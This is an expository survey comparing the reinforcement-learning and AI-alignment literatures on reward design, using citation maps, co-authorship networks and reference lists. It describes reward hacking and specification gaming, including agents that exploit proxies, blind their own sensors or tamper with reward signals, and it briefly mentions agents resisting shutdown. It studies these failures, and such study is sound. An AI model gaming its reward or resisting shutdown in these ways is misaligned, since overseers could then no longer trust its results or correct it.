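# Reward design in reinforcement learning and in AI alignment: two literatures compared

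## Reward functions and the two research communities that study them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. Someone has to decide what earns reward, and a poor choice can produce an agent that collects a lot of reward while doing its intended task badly. RL researchers have worked on that choice since the 1990s, mostly to help agents learn faster or pick up skills from people. A second group, concerned with the safety of advanced AI and with keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, later took up the same subject, often in different venues and with different terms. Whether the two groups worked on the same problem without reading each other's work bears on who deserves credit for which ideas and how much effort went into rediscovering known results.

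### How a reward function defines a task

RL researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and a reward function, which gives a number for each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

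r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose a robot vacuum works in a single room whose floor is either clean or dirty, and it can vacuum, wait, or empty its bag onto the floor. The floor starts dirty, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the designer gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot picks up dirt, vacuuming once and then waiting has a return of 1. Alternating forever between vacuuming and emptying the bag has a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, so training favors the robot that makes the mess. If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor, alternating still has a return of about 5.3, but vacuuming once and then waiting has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, so training favors the robot that keeps the floor clean.

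The clean floor is the true objective, what the designer wants. The amount of dirt collected is the proxy reward, the measurable stand-in that the designer trains the agent on. Alignment researchers call the messy policy reward hacking because it gets a high proxy reward while doing badly on the true objective. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) has a cruder version, in which the robot punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. Specification gaming, a closely related term, means satisfying the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended outcome.

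Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that, besides defining the task, reward can supply "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn efficiently. Adding these is called reward shaping. Abel and Herrmann (2025) illustrate it with chess in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh. The agent gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the designer adds 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.5 for a queen and so on. The agent now gets feedback long before the game ends, but the bonuses can change which way of playing is best. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. It assigns a score to every state and adds the discounted change in that score to the reward at each step.

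Designers can also try to learn the reward function from people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers it from observed behavior. The obvious obstacle is identifiability, or whether the available data could single out one reward function. Abel and Herrmann have their students find the difficulty themselves. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the zero function is consistent with any behavior. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) starts from comparisons between behaviors instead of numerical rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the later and broader name for training on an objective learned from human judgments, and most people now know it from language models. RLHF usually involves training a reward model to predict how people would judge a behavior, then using its predictions as the reward.

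Terminology varies, which makes the two literatures harder to search together. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) use "reward model" for any function that stands in for the desired objective, including one an engineer writes by hand. To find older RL papers on the same subject, a reader would have to search for "reward function" or "reward design".

### The reward hypothesis

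Most RL work assumes what Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, called the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. If the hypothesis is right, every true objective has a reward function that captures it, and reward hacking is a failure to find that function. Otherwise, some objectives have no such function. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the hypothesis one of the field's dogmas but acknowledges that it inspired much of what RL has achieved.

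In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of the agent, and between lotteries over such histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if those preferences satisfy five conditions. The person holding the goal must be able to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. The ranking must contain no cycles. Mixing two options with the same chance of a third must not change their order. For any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two must be exactly as good. These four conditions come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they are enough to yield a reward, though possibly one that depends on everything the agent has done. The fifth condition, which removes that dependence, is that putting the same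 step in front of two histories must scale the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor is the discount, which in their theorem may vary from step to step.

Ordinary goals can violate at least one of these conditions. For example, maximizing one quantity while keeping the expected total of another above a limit violates the third and fourth. Abel and colleagues had already shown that some tasks have no Markov reward in a given environment. One such task is for a robot to keep moving around a circular track in the same direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise. A reward that makes both options optimal makes the two directions equally good at every point, so switching back and forth is also optimal. They also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function where one exists and report when none does.

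In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate proved that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks that involve several objectives, risk aversion, or requirements about what must remain possible. They presented this at a workshop on machine learning safety, while Bowling and colleagues, who also discuss multiple objectives and risk, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Researchers were examining the most basic assumption of RL at both kinds of venue at about the same time.

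### Two overlapping communities

The RL and alignment communities differ in where they publish, their stated goals, and whom they cite. RL researchers publish their reward work at ICML and the AAAI conference, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and at robotics meetings. They typically want an agent to master a given task with as little training as possible. Many of them never write a reward function. In the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) observes that most RL research reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made rewards, and that the choice of reward becomes decisive only when someone applies RL to a real problem. Roy sorts the methods for choosing a reward into reward composition, which assembles a reward from parts and includes shaping, and reward modeling, which learns one from demonstrations, preferences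 or language.

The alignment community has organized itself more around institutions than around methods. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) charts the field by the research agendas of organizations, including the companies OpenAI and DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit with a mathematical focus), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. It puts value specification, the problem of getting such a system to pursue the right goals, first among the problems that recur across the agendas, and it treats reward gaming as part of that problem. Much of this work circulates as arXiv preprints, company blog posts and forum discussions. For instance, *Scalar reward is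 not enough for aligned AGI* is a forum post whose writers had argued against a strong form of the reward hypothesis in a preprint, and it answers objections from earlier online discussion.

A convenient marker for the point where alignment work turned to mainstream machine learning is a preprint of June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They set aside scenarios of superintelligence as needlessly speculative for their purpose and wrote about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates five problems:

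- The robot may knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (negative side effects).
- It may game its reward, for instance by disabling its vision so that it sees no messes (reward hacking).
- People may lack the time to check its work as carefully as they would like (scalable oversight).
- It may try something disastrous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
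- It may carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

The section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on reward hacking matters most for a comparison with RL. Amodei and colleagues argue that bad objectives arise from general causes, not just from individual designers' mistakes. An agent sees the world through imperfect sensors, so a designer often ends up rewarding how things appear. Complicated systems have more bugs for the agent to exploit. A reward that refers to an abstract idea may depend on a neural network that odd inputs can fool. A measure may track success only until something optimizes it hard, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, if cleaner offices tend to use more bleach, a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Some measures reinforce themselves, as when an advertising system shows popular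 ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. Finally, the reward has to exist physically, in a sensor or a circuit that a capable agent could tamper with.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes several remedies, which it describes as tentative. They include capping the reward, combining several rewards, learning a fixed reward function before the agent starts to act (as in IRL), and planting deliberate vulnerabilities as trip wires to catch an agent that exploits them. The paper also says that safe exploration and distributional shift had a sizable body of earlier research behind them, while wrong objective functions had less. That is fair if one counts only work on agents that exploit their rewards, but much harder to defend if one also counts the RL literature on shaping and reward inference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats the earlier paper as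 a commonly cited taxonomy, so the earlier paper's account of prior research has likely reached many later readers.

The main dates on both sides run as follows.

- 1998–2000: At ICML, Randløv and Alstrøm describe an agent that learns to ride a bicycle with the help of shaping rewards; Ng, Harada and Russell prove the theorem behind potential-based shaping; Ng and Russell publish algorithms for IRL.
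- 2004: Sutton states the reward hypothesis. Abbeel and Ng use IRL to train agents from demonstrations.
- 2008: Omohundro argues in "The basic AI drives", at a conference on artificial general intelligence, that agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Ziebart and colleagues publish maximum-entropy IRL, a standard answer to the identifiability problem.
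- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brings misspecified objectives to a wide public.
- 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears, as does cooperative IRL, in which a person and a robot work together toward the person's goals.
- 2017: Wirth and colleagues survey PbRL. Christiano and colleagues train deep RL agents from human comparisons.
- 2018: Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose learned reward models as a research program for alignment.
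- 2020: Krakovna and colleagues publish their post on specification gaming on DeepMind's blog.
- 2022: *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the term a formal definition.

The boundary between the two communities is fuzzy, as Stuart Russell's work shows most clearly. He co-wrote the 1999 shaping theorem and the 2000 IRL paper, then led a 2015 statement of research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI and co-invented cooperative IRL. He also continued to work on shaping. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) cites a theoretical paper on it by Lidayan, Dennis and Russell.

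Papers also cross between the two communities. Abel and colleagues, writing within RL, devote a paragraph of their background section to misspecified rewards and cite alignment work there. The reading list at the end of the Edinburgh lecture has a separate entry for "Reward and Safety", but it puts Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper under preferences, next to the RL survey by Wirth and colleagues, even though Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Recent work on reward design draws on both literatures. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites both *Concrete Problems* and the shaping theorem, while *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) cite the DeepMind post. The labels therefore fit papers better than people, and fit papers from around 2010 better than recent ones.

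Other fields ran into the same difficulty. Economists know it from incentive contracts, where workers paid for the measured part of a job tend to neglect the rest. Researchers in evolutionary computation, where a fitness function serves as the reward, have also met it. Amodei and colleagues cite an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up emissions from a nearby PC.

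### Gaps, duplicated results and transfers

The claim that two literatures ignored each other can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. One is a citation gap, where a paper does not cite relevant earlier work from the other literature. For example, the 170 references in *Concrete Problems* include the IRL paper of 2000 but not the shaping theorem of 1999, which concerns how well-meant extra rewards lead an agent astray. Dates and a reference list are enough to show the omission, but most disputes will be about whether the omitted work was relevant. A defender could reply that shaping theory covers what can safely be added to a correct reward, whereas Amodei and colleagues worried about rewards that were wrong from the start.

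A gap does not prove ignorance either. The same paper's acknowledgments thank Chelsea Finn and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Both had just published on forms of IRL, so the team was in touch with people who knew the RL side well. Showing that someone had not read a paper would require a first-hand account or an error that reading it would have prevented.

A result is duplicated if both literatures reached substantially the same finding, whether or not the later authors knew of the earlier one. Shared subject matter is not enough, so the test is to compare the two statements, with their assumptions, and see whether one follows from the other. Skalse and Abate conclude that some risk-averse goals have no Markov reward, and so do Bowling and colleagues. But Bowling and colleagues also give necessary and sufficient conditions, and note that in their example a richer description of the state fixes the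 problem, so this is at most a partial duplication. Whether the later paper cites the earlier one does not settle the question, since authors can cite a theorem and still prove much the same thing again in new notation.

An idea has transferred when people on one side took it from the other and used it. A mention in an introduction is weak evidence of this, because authors often cite works that didn't influence them. A definition, algorithm or proof that the later work builds on is much better evidence, as is a shared author. Cooperative IRL has both. It takes the problem of inferring a person's reward function and changes it so that the person and the robot act together, and it shares an author, Russell, with the earlier work. People also carry ideas across when they change jobs or supervise students. These transfers may be missing from reference lists even when they can be traced through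 people's careers, which leaves open the question of who received the credit.

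## What citation maps and co-authorship networks show

Researchers can measure how separate two groups of scientists are by counting the links between them, such as citations or jointly written papers. No published map seems to compare RL with alignment directly. The closest evidence is a citation map of AI research in which the main clusters on learning rewards from people lay in one area and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in another. Most of the other studies either compare AI safety with AI ethics or map AI safety alone.

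### How a citation map groups papers

A citation map shows each paper as a point and each citation as a line between two points. An algorithm then divides the points into clusters, so that papers have many lines to others in their own cluster and few to the rest. Suppose paper C cites A and B, and B cites A, while F cites D and E, and E cites D. If F also cites A, the algorithm would still put A, B and C in one cluster and D, E and F in another, because there are three citations within each trio and only one between the two. Separate clusters therefore show only that citations between them are sparse compared with those inside each one. Each paper belongs to just one cluster, even if it draws equally on two literatures.

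The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, built a citation map of all of science. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used it to look for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They used "reward learning" to mean methods in which a system learns what its objective should be, instead of having a designer specify it directly.

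They took their search terms from three descriptions of the field written from a safety perspective: a post by DeepMind's safety researchers, a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy, and the 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues. For reward learning, the terms included "inverse reinforcement learning", "imitation learning" and "human feedback", along with alignment terms such as "specification gaming" and "wireheading" (an agent tampering with its own reward signal). The list included neither "reward shaping" nor "reward hacking", so papers on shaping could be included only if they shared a cluster with papers that used the other terms.

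Toner and Acharya kept any cluster in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. The low threshold helped them find related work that used different terminology, but also let in a lot of irrelevant material. They read 20 to 30 recent titles from each of the 42 clusters that passed, and threw out clusters on topics such as spelling correction and health records. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the remaining 13 to estimate the share of relevant papers, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. They dropped every cluster with an estimated share below 40%, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total. Three of the eight concerned reward learning.

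### Where reward learning ended up

All three clusters were within human–robot interaction. The brief gives the relevance estimates in both its main text and an appendix, and the two sets sometimes differ.

| Subject of the cluster | Papers | Relevant (main text) | Relevant (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots learning from people and working with them, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% | 68% |
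| IRL, human feedback, demonstrations and other interactive setups | 1,352 | 81% | 56% |
| Ways for people to take part in training robots, such as teaching and feedback | 435 | 62% | 59% |

The brief does not explain the differences. All the estimates meet the 40% cutoff, so the choice of clusters does not change, but the 25-point gap in the second row is far outside the stated margin of error. That cluster bears most directly on IRL and RLHF, and it is either the most or the least relevant of the three, depending on which estimate is used. The main figures imply about 2,900 relevant papers across the three clusters, while the appendix figures imply about 2,550.

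A more basic uncertainty is what counts as reward learning. Toner and Acharya were unsure whether to include learning from demonstrations, in which a robot observes a task and tries to replicate it, because much of that work did not seem aimed at richer reward functions. They included it, and it makes up most of the largest cluster.

The three most cited works in these clusters were a 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration by Argall and colleagues, Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper on IRL, and Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on IRL. All three appeared well before *Concrete Problems*, which was in a cluster that Toner and Acharya had not been looking for. That cluster held 1,268 papers, too few of them about AI to pass the original search. Its most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicts that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence within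 a few decades. *Concrete Problems* came second, followed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Toner and Acharya judged 41% of the cluster relevant to safety but found only a little technical work in it.

The map does not prove that alignment researchers and reward-learning researchers ignored each other. *Concrete Problems* covers reward hacking as one of five problems, and anyone writing about AI risk in general had reason to cite it alongside Bostrom. Its position on the map may reflect those writers' citations more than the citations of researchers who worked on rewards. Toner and Acharya do not report how many citations ran between this cluster and the three on reward learning, which would measure the gap. Nor do they locate the main alignment papers on reward learning, such as the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They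 mention that work on reward learning with deep RL might have been placed in a general deep RL cluster, which their method would have excluded.

The brief offers some direct evidence about researchers' aims. Toner and Acharya concluded that reward learning might be "a more awkward fit" for the concept of AI safety than robustness or interpretability. They knew of individual researchers who worked on it because goals are hard to specify, but much of the work in the clusters was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. On this evidence, robotics was the more common purpose.

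The map they used also predates an update in August 2021, before RLHF became a standard way to train language models. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset compiled in 2026, counts 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. A map drawn now could well give RLHF a large cluster of its own, far from robotics. A later survey by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, *The state of global AI safety research*, drew on an updated version of the map. The clusters it highlights as prominent and fast-growing cover themes such as data poisoning, fairness and explainable machine learning, but reward learning is not among the themes it lists. This is weak evidence because the survey describes only selected clusters.

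### Co-authorship and homophily

Joint papers are a stronger sign of contact than citations, since people who write together have usually exchanged ideas. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used joint papers to study the split between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with accountability and with present harms such as bias. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and cut these to 6,442 with a keyword search and a language-model filter. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labeled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together. The author network covers the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set.

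Homophily is the share of ties that join two members of the same group. In an invented network of 213 ties, 100 join two safety authors, 77 join two ethics authors and 36 join one of each, so 177 ties, or 83.1%, stay within a group. Of the 136 ties that involve a safety author, 100 (73.5%) join two safety authors. For ethics authors, the figure is 77 of 113 (68.1%). The overall percentage is higher than either of these because a tie between the groups counts only once in the total but lowers the percentage for both groups. Roytburg and Miller report almost exactly these percentages: 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

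However, the way Roytburg and Miller label authors makes this reading hard to support. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two cannot have written a paper together. If Roytburg and Miller applied the rule as they describe it, every tie from a pure group to someone outside it goes to a mixed author, and mixed authors are 51% of the network. The same three percentages would result from 100 ties between safety authors, 77 between ethics authors, 177 between mixed authors, and 36 from each pure group to mixed authors. In that network, only 42% of ties would join two people from the same pure group. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one side, but they don't give the raw counts needed to check this.

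Some homophily also comes from the labeling method, because co-authors get their labels partly from the papers they share. The significance tests cannot correct for this, because they compare the real network with versions in which the labels or ties are random, which breaks the connection between labels and shared papers.

The other main result is that a few people connect the two communities. The 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. (The abstract attributes these links to 5% of papers, even in the version Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026, but the results table ranks authors.) With the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected people and would appear however the network was divided.

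The evidence on distance is somewhat better. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are within five steps of each other in the network, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But pairs of ethics authors are even less likely to be that close (15.0%).

The study is at best an analogy for RL and alignment. RL is not one of its groups, and its safety keywords include "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "human feedback", so an RL researcher who wrote about any of these could easily count as a safety author. The twelve conferences include no robotics meetings, although CSET's clusters suggest that much of the reward-learning literature is about robots. The study also leaves out journals, preprints and everything before 2020, which excludes *Concrete Problems*, a 2016 preprint. A similar study of RL and alignment would be feasible, and could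 avoid the built-in homophily by labeling authors from their early papers and counting ties only in later ones.

In a smaller 2026 project on AI safety, doctoral students in social science hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, starting from landmark papers and checking their choices against expert reading lists. They then mapped the network of 1,815 authors, more than 95% of whom belong to a single connected group. Fewer than 10% had several affiliations across the papers, but these authors make up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had changed employers mid-career. Universities were more central than Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, although these companies produced the most papers. Fellowship programs that draw mentors from universities may partly explain this.

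This fits the idea that people carry methods with them when they change jobs. But all 200 papers come from what safety researchers regard as their own canon, so the network cannot show how often the same people wrote with RL researchers outside it. The network could be this dense whether or not the safety community is isolated from other RL researchers.

### Reinforcement learning inside maps of AI safety

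Maps based on the words in papers, instead of citations or authors, tend to put a good deal of RL inside AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and plotted which terms occur together in titles and abstracts. One of the four groups of terms was safe RL, which is mainly research on keeping an agent within constraints in an uncertain environment, a different problem from choosing its reward. But the review also has a category for AI systems that escape their designers' control. Its two examples of influential work there, chosen by citation count, are an imitation-learning method based on IRL and a paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. The review therefore classes a paper from the IRL tradition and one on RLHF as safety research, though their authors might not have.

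Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, expanded the collection to 1,780 safety papers and compared it with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Terms related to RL were among those that best distinguished safety from ethics. The comparison included no separate collection of ordinary RL papers, so it shows only that safety papers discuss RL more than ethics papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that communities that share venues but keep separate agendas may "rediscover" each other's concepts without citing them. They were writing about safety and ethics, and did not count cases of this.

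Alignment research may not be a single community either. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an automated analysis of alignment work, found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel. Some of these subfields could be close to RL while others have little to do with it, so a single number for the distance between RL and alignment might hide large differences among them.

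The definition of safety also affects how large the field appears. Toner and Acharya's eight clusters amount to less than 1% of AI research, while ETO puts the share at 2%. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and puts the share at 4.2% overall, rising from 0.3% to 8.3%. Some of the difference comes from the years and venues covered, but a technique like RLHF can count as safety research in one scheme and ordinary machine learning in another.

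Very coarse maps avoid that choice but don't show the boundary between the two literatures. In *Fragmentation of AI research*, Draux plotted citations among 172 fields from 2014 to 2023 and found AI and machine learning closely linked. RL and alignment papers would mostly fall into those two fields.

### What links leave out

A citation map does not show whether authors read what they cited, and it counts a passing mention the same as a proof built on the cited theorem. A researcher who learned IRL from a colleague and cited nobody adds no line to the map. Comparing reference lists paper by paper can resolve some of these cases. Co-authorship networks also miss some intellectual exchange, since people can follow each other's work closely for years without writing anything together. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network measures social and institutional separation, not necessarily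 a lack of intellectual exchange.

Forum posts are a larger omission. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts because these usually lack usable metadata, even though they note that new safety research often appears there first. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers up to 2019 and found that reward hacking was among the topics with few papers. They pointed out that many ideas appeared only in preprints, blogs and the comments under them, which they thought made reinvention more likely. They did not trace any reinvented result, so this is only a plausible guess. Still, their account suggests that maps of published papers are least complete for the kind of writing in which an alignment researcher might have repeated or credited an RL result.

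Authors who belong to both groups are hard to classify on any map that labels people. Russell's IRL paper with Ng is among the most cited in CSET's robotics clusters, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, is on Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of safety organizations. If a study counts Russell as an RL researcher, joint papers with alignment researchers look like links between the communities, but if it counts Russell as an alignment researcher, the same papers become links within one group and the gap looks wider. A "mixed" label avoids the choice, but it removes from both groups the people most likely to have carried ideas between them.

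## Who cites whom: a comparison of reference lists

A citation map shows how densely two literatures are linked, while reference lists and the text around each citation show which works a paper cites and what it uses them for. Six papers on reward functions from 2022 to 2026 cite well-known works from the other community at least as often as those from their own. None of the six cites the early research on learning from rankings of behavior, even where it is directly relevant.

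### Ten works to look for

Five well-known works from each literature serve as markers. The RL markers are:

- **Shaping theorem:** Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper on potential-based shaping.
- **IRL:** Ng and Russell's algorithms of 2000.
- **Live feedback:** a 2009 paper by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, in which a person trains an agent by rating its actions as it goes along.
- **Optimal rewards:** two papers by Satinder Singh and colleagues (2009 and 2010) on choosing the reward that makes a limited agent do best by the designer's own standard.
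- **Rankings:** two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues (2011 and 2012), in which an agent learns from an expert's rankings of its behavior.

The alignment markers are:

- ***Concrete Problems*:** the 2016 preprint by Amodei and colleagues.
- **Reward modeling:** the 2018 research program by Leike and colleagues.
- **Gaming post:** the 2020 DeepMind post on specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues.
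- **Faulty-proxy experiments:** a 2022 paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who trained agents on imperfect rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.
- **Formal definition:** *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, also from 2022.

This section compares the reference lists of six papers, including the formal-definition paper. Two others have aims closer to alignment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a reward that confuses means with ends can lead to the worst possible policy. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trains a simulated robot that can hide dirt under a rug instead of throwing it away.

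The remaining three are closer to RL. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for designing rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how well a reward function matches a person's ranking of behaviors. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) presents a method for learning a reward from preferences between imagined runs, without first collecting real ones.

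These six papers are a hand-picked sample, too selective to support statistics. All of them concern how people design rewards or how rewards fail, so both literatures are relevant to them. Ordinary RL papers probably cite alignment work much less. The reference lists range from six entries in Osei to 76 in Ibrahim and colleagues. In the table, a work counts as missing only if it already existed and is relevant to the paper's subject, and relevance is sometimes hard to judge.

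| Paper | Closer to | Cited from the other literature | Relevant there but missing | Cited from its own literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* | Alignment | Shaping theorem, IRL | Optimal rewards | Reward modeling, gaming post, faulty-proxy experiments |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | RL | *Concrete Problems* | Reward modeling, gaming post, faulty-proxy experiments, formal definition | Shaping theorem, optimal rewards |
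| *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* | RL | *Concrete Problems*, faulty-proxy experiments, formal definition | Gaming post | Shaping theorem, optimal rewards |
| *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* | Alignment | Shaping theorem, live feedback, optimal rewards | IRL, rankings | None |
| *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* | RL | *Concrete Problems*, gaming post, faulty-proxy experiments | Reward modeling, formal definition | None |
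| Osei | Alignment | Shaping theorem | Optimal rewards | Gaming post, formal definition |

All three alignment papers cite the shaping theorem, but none cites *Concrete Problems*. All three RL papers cite *Concrete Problems*, but only two cite the shaping theorem. Altogether, the six papers cite markers from the other literature 13 times and markers from their own nine times.

The likely reason is that researchers cite the standard reference when they write about the other field and something more specific when they write about their own. For example, two of the alignment papers cite an OpenAI blog post on the danger of a badly chosen reward, in which a boat-racing agent drove in circles collecting points. This comparison uses famous works as markers, which favors this pattern, so the totals do not show that researchers generally prefer the other field's work.

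### Have the lists merged?

The two literatures have shown signs of converging since 2016, when *Concrete Problems* left out the shaping theorem. On the RL side, Abel and colleagues already cited alignment work on misspecified rewards in 2021. But the references that recent papers share are mostly a few famous works.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* both deal with learning a reward from people's choices between behaviors. The first has 38 references and the second has 29, but only three appear in both: Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, a 2018 follow-up on Atari games, and a 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues on how people form preferences.

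Research on rewards is so spread out that even two RL papers on neighboring topics can share few references, so a small overlap does not necessarily show a gap between communities. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* have a co-author in common, and the later paper uses the earlier one's score to evaluate its results. Yet they share only two references, *Concrete Problems* and the faulty-proxy experiments, both from the alignment side.

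### What an omission can show

Those two papers share a co-author, Knox, who also co-wrote the 2009 paper on live feedback. Neither cites the 2009 paper, although one is about learning rewards from human judgments. Knox knew the work, so the omission must have another cause, such as lack of space or a newer paper that covers the point.

A blank entry in the table can also mislead because a paper may draw on alignment work other than the five markers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites none of the markers, but it discusses agents that resist being shut down and cites Omohundro, Bostrom and two other well-known alignment papers on the subject.

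The most consequential omission concerns optimal rewards. Ibrahim and colleagues set out the idea formally. Let F(h) measure how well an agent did over its whole history h. The optimal reward r* is the one that leads to the highest average F(h) when the agent learns from it, across the environments it might face:

r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

An agent with limited abilities may do better with a reward r* that differs from the designer's measure. Similarly, people evolved to enjoy food and play for their own sake, although both matter to fitness only indirectly. The review also describes a 2010 method in which the designer's objective stays fixed while an algorithm adjusts a separate reward for the agent, keeping the changes that raise the agent's score on that objective.

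By 2010, RL researchers had a formal framework with two reward functions, one for what the designer wants and another for training the agent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* uses the same two functions, calling them the true reward and the proxy, but studies when optimizing the proxy could lead to worse results under the true reward. It calls a pair hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other. If the agent can use any policy, including stochastic ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that treat every policy as equally good.

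By that standard, a reward that Singh and colleagues would call optimal is usually hackable, because it is meant to depart from the designer's ranking, though it may still be the best reward to use. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* says that its definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. It does not cite the work on optimal rewards, which would have supplied examples of such proxies. It does not duplicate that work either, since the earlier researchers did not prove the theorem.

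Reference lists also affect claims about who came first. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* says that, to its authors' knowledge, the faulty-proxy experiments of 2022 were the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on reward hacking. That may be true of papers devoted to the subject, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* pairs the boat race with Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent of 1998, which earned reward for approaching its goal and ended up circling it. It also quotes Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook, which warned that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without achieving the real goal. None of the other five papers cites the bicycle study. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites the 2018 edition of the textbook, but only as an introduction to RL.

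### Citations that do some work

Two of the alignment papers build on the shaping theorem, one in a proof and the other in an experiment.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* uses shaping in the proof of its main theorem. The proof represents each policy by its visit counts, meaning how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. With three states and two actions, for example, there are six counts. The proof depends on how many of the counts can vary independently.

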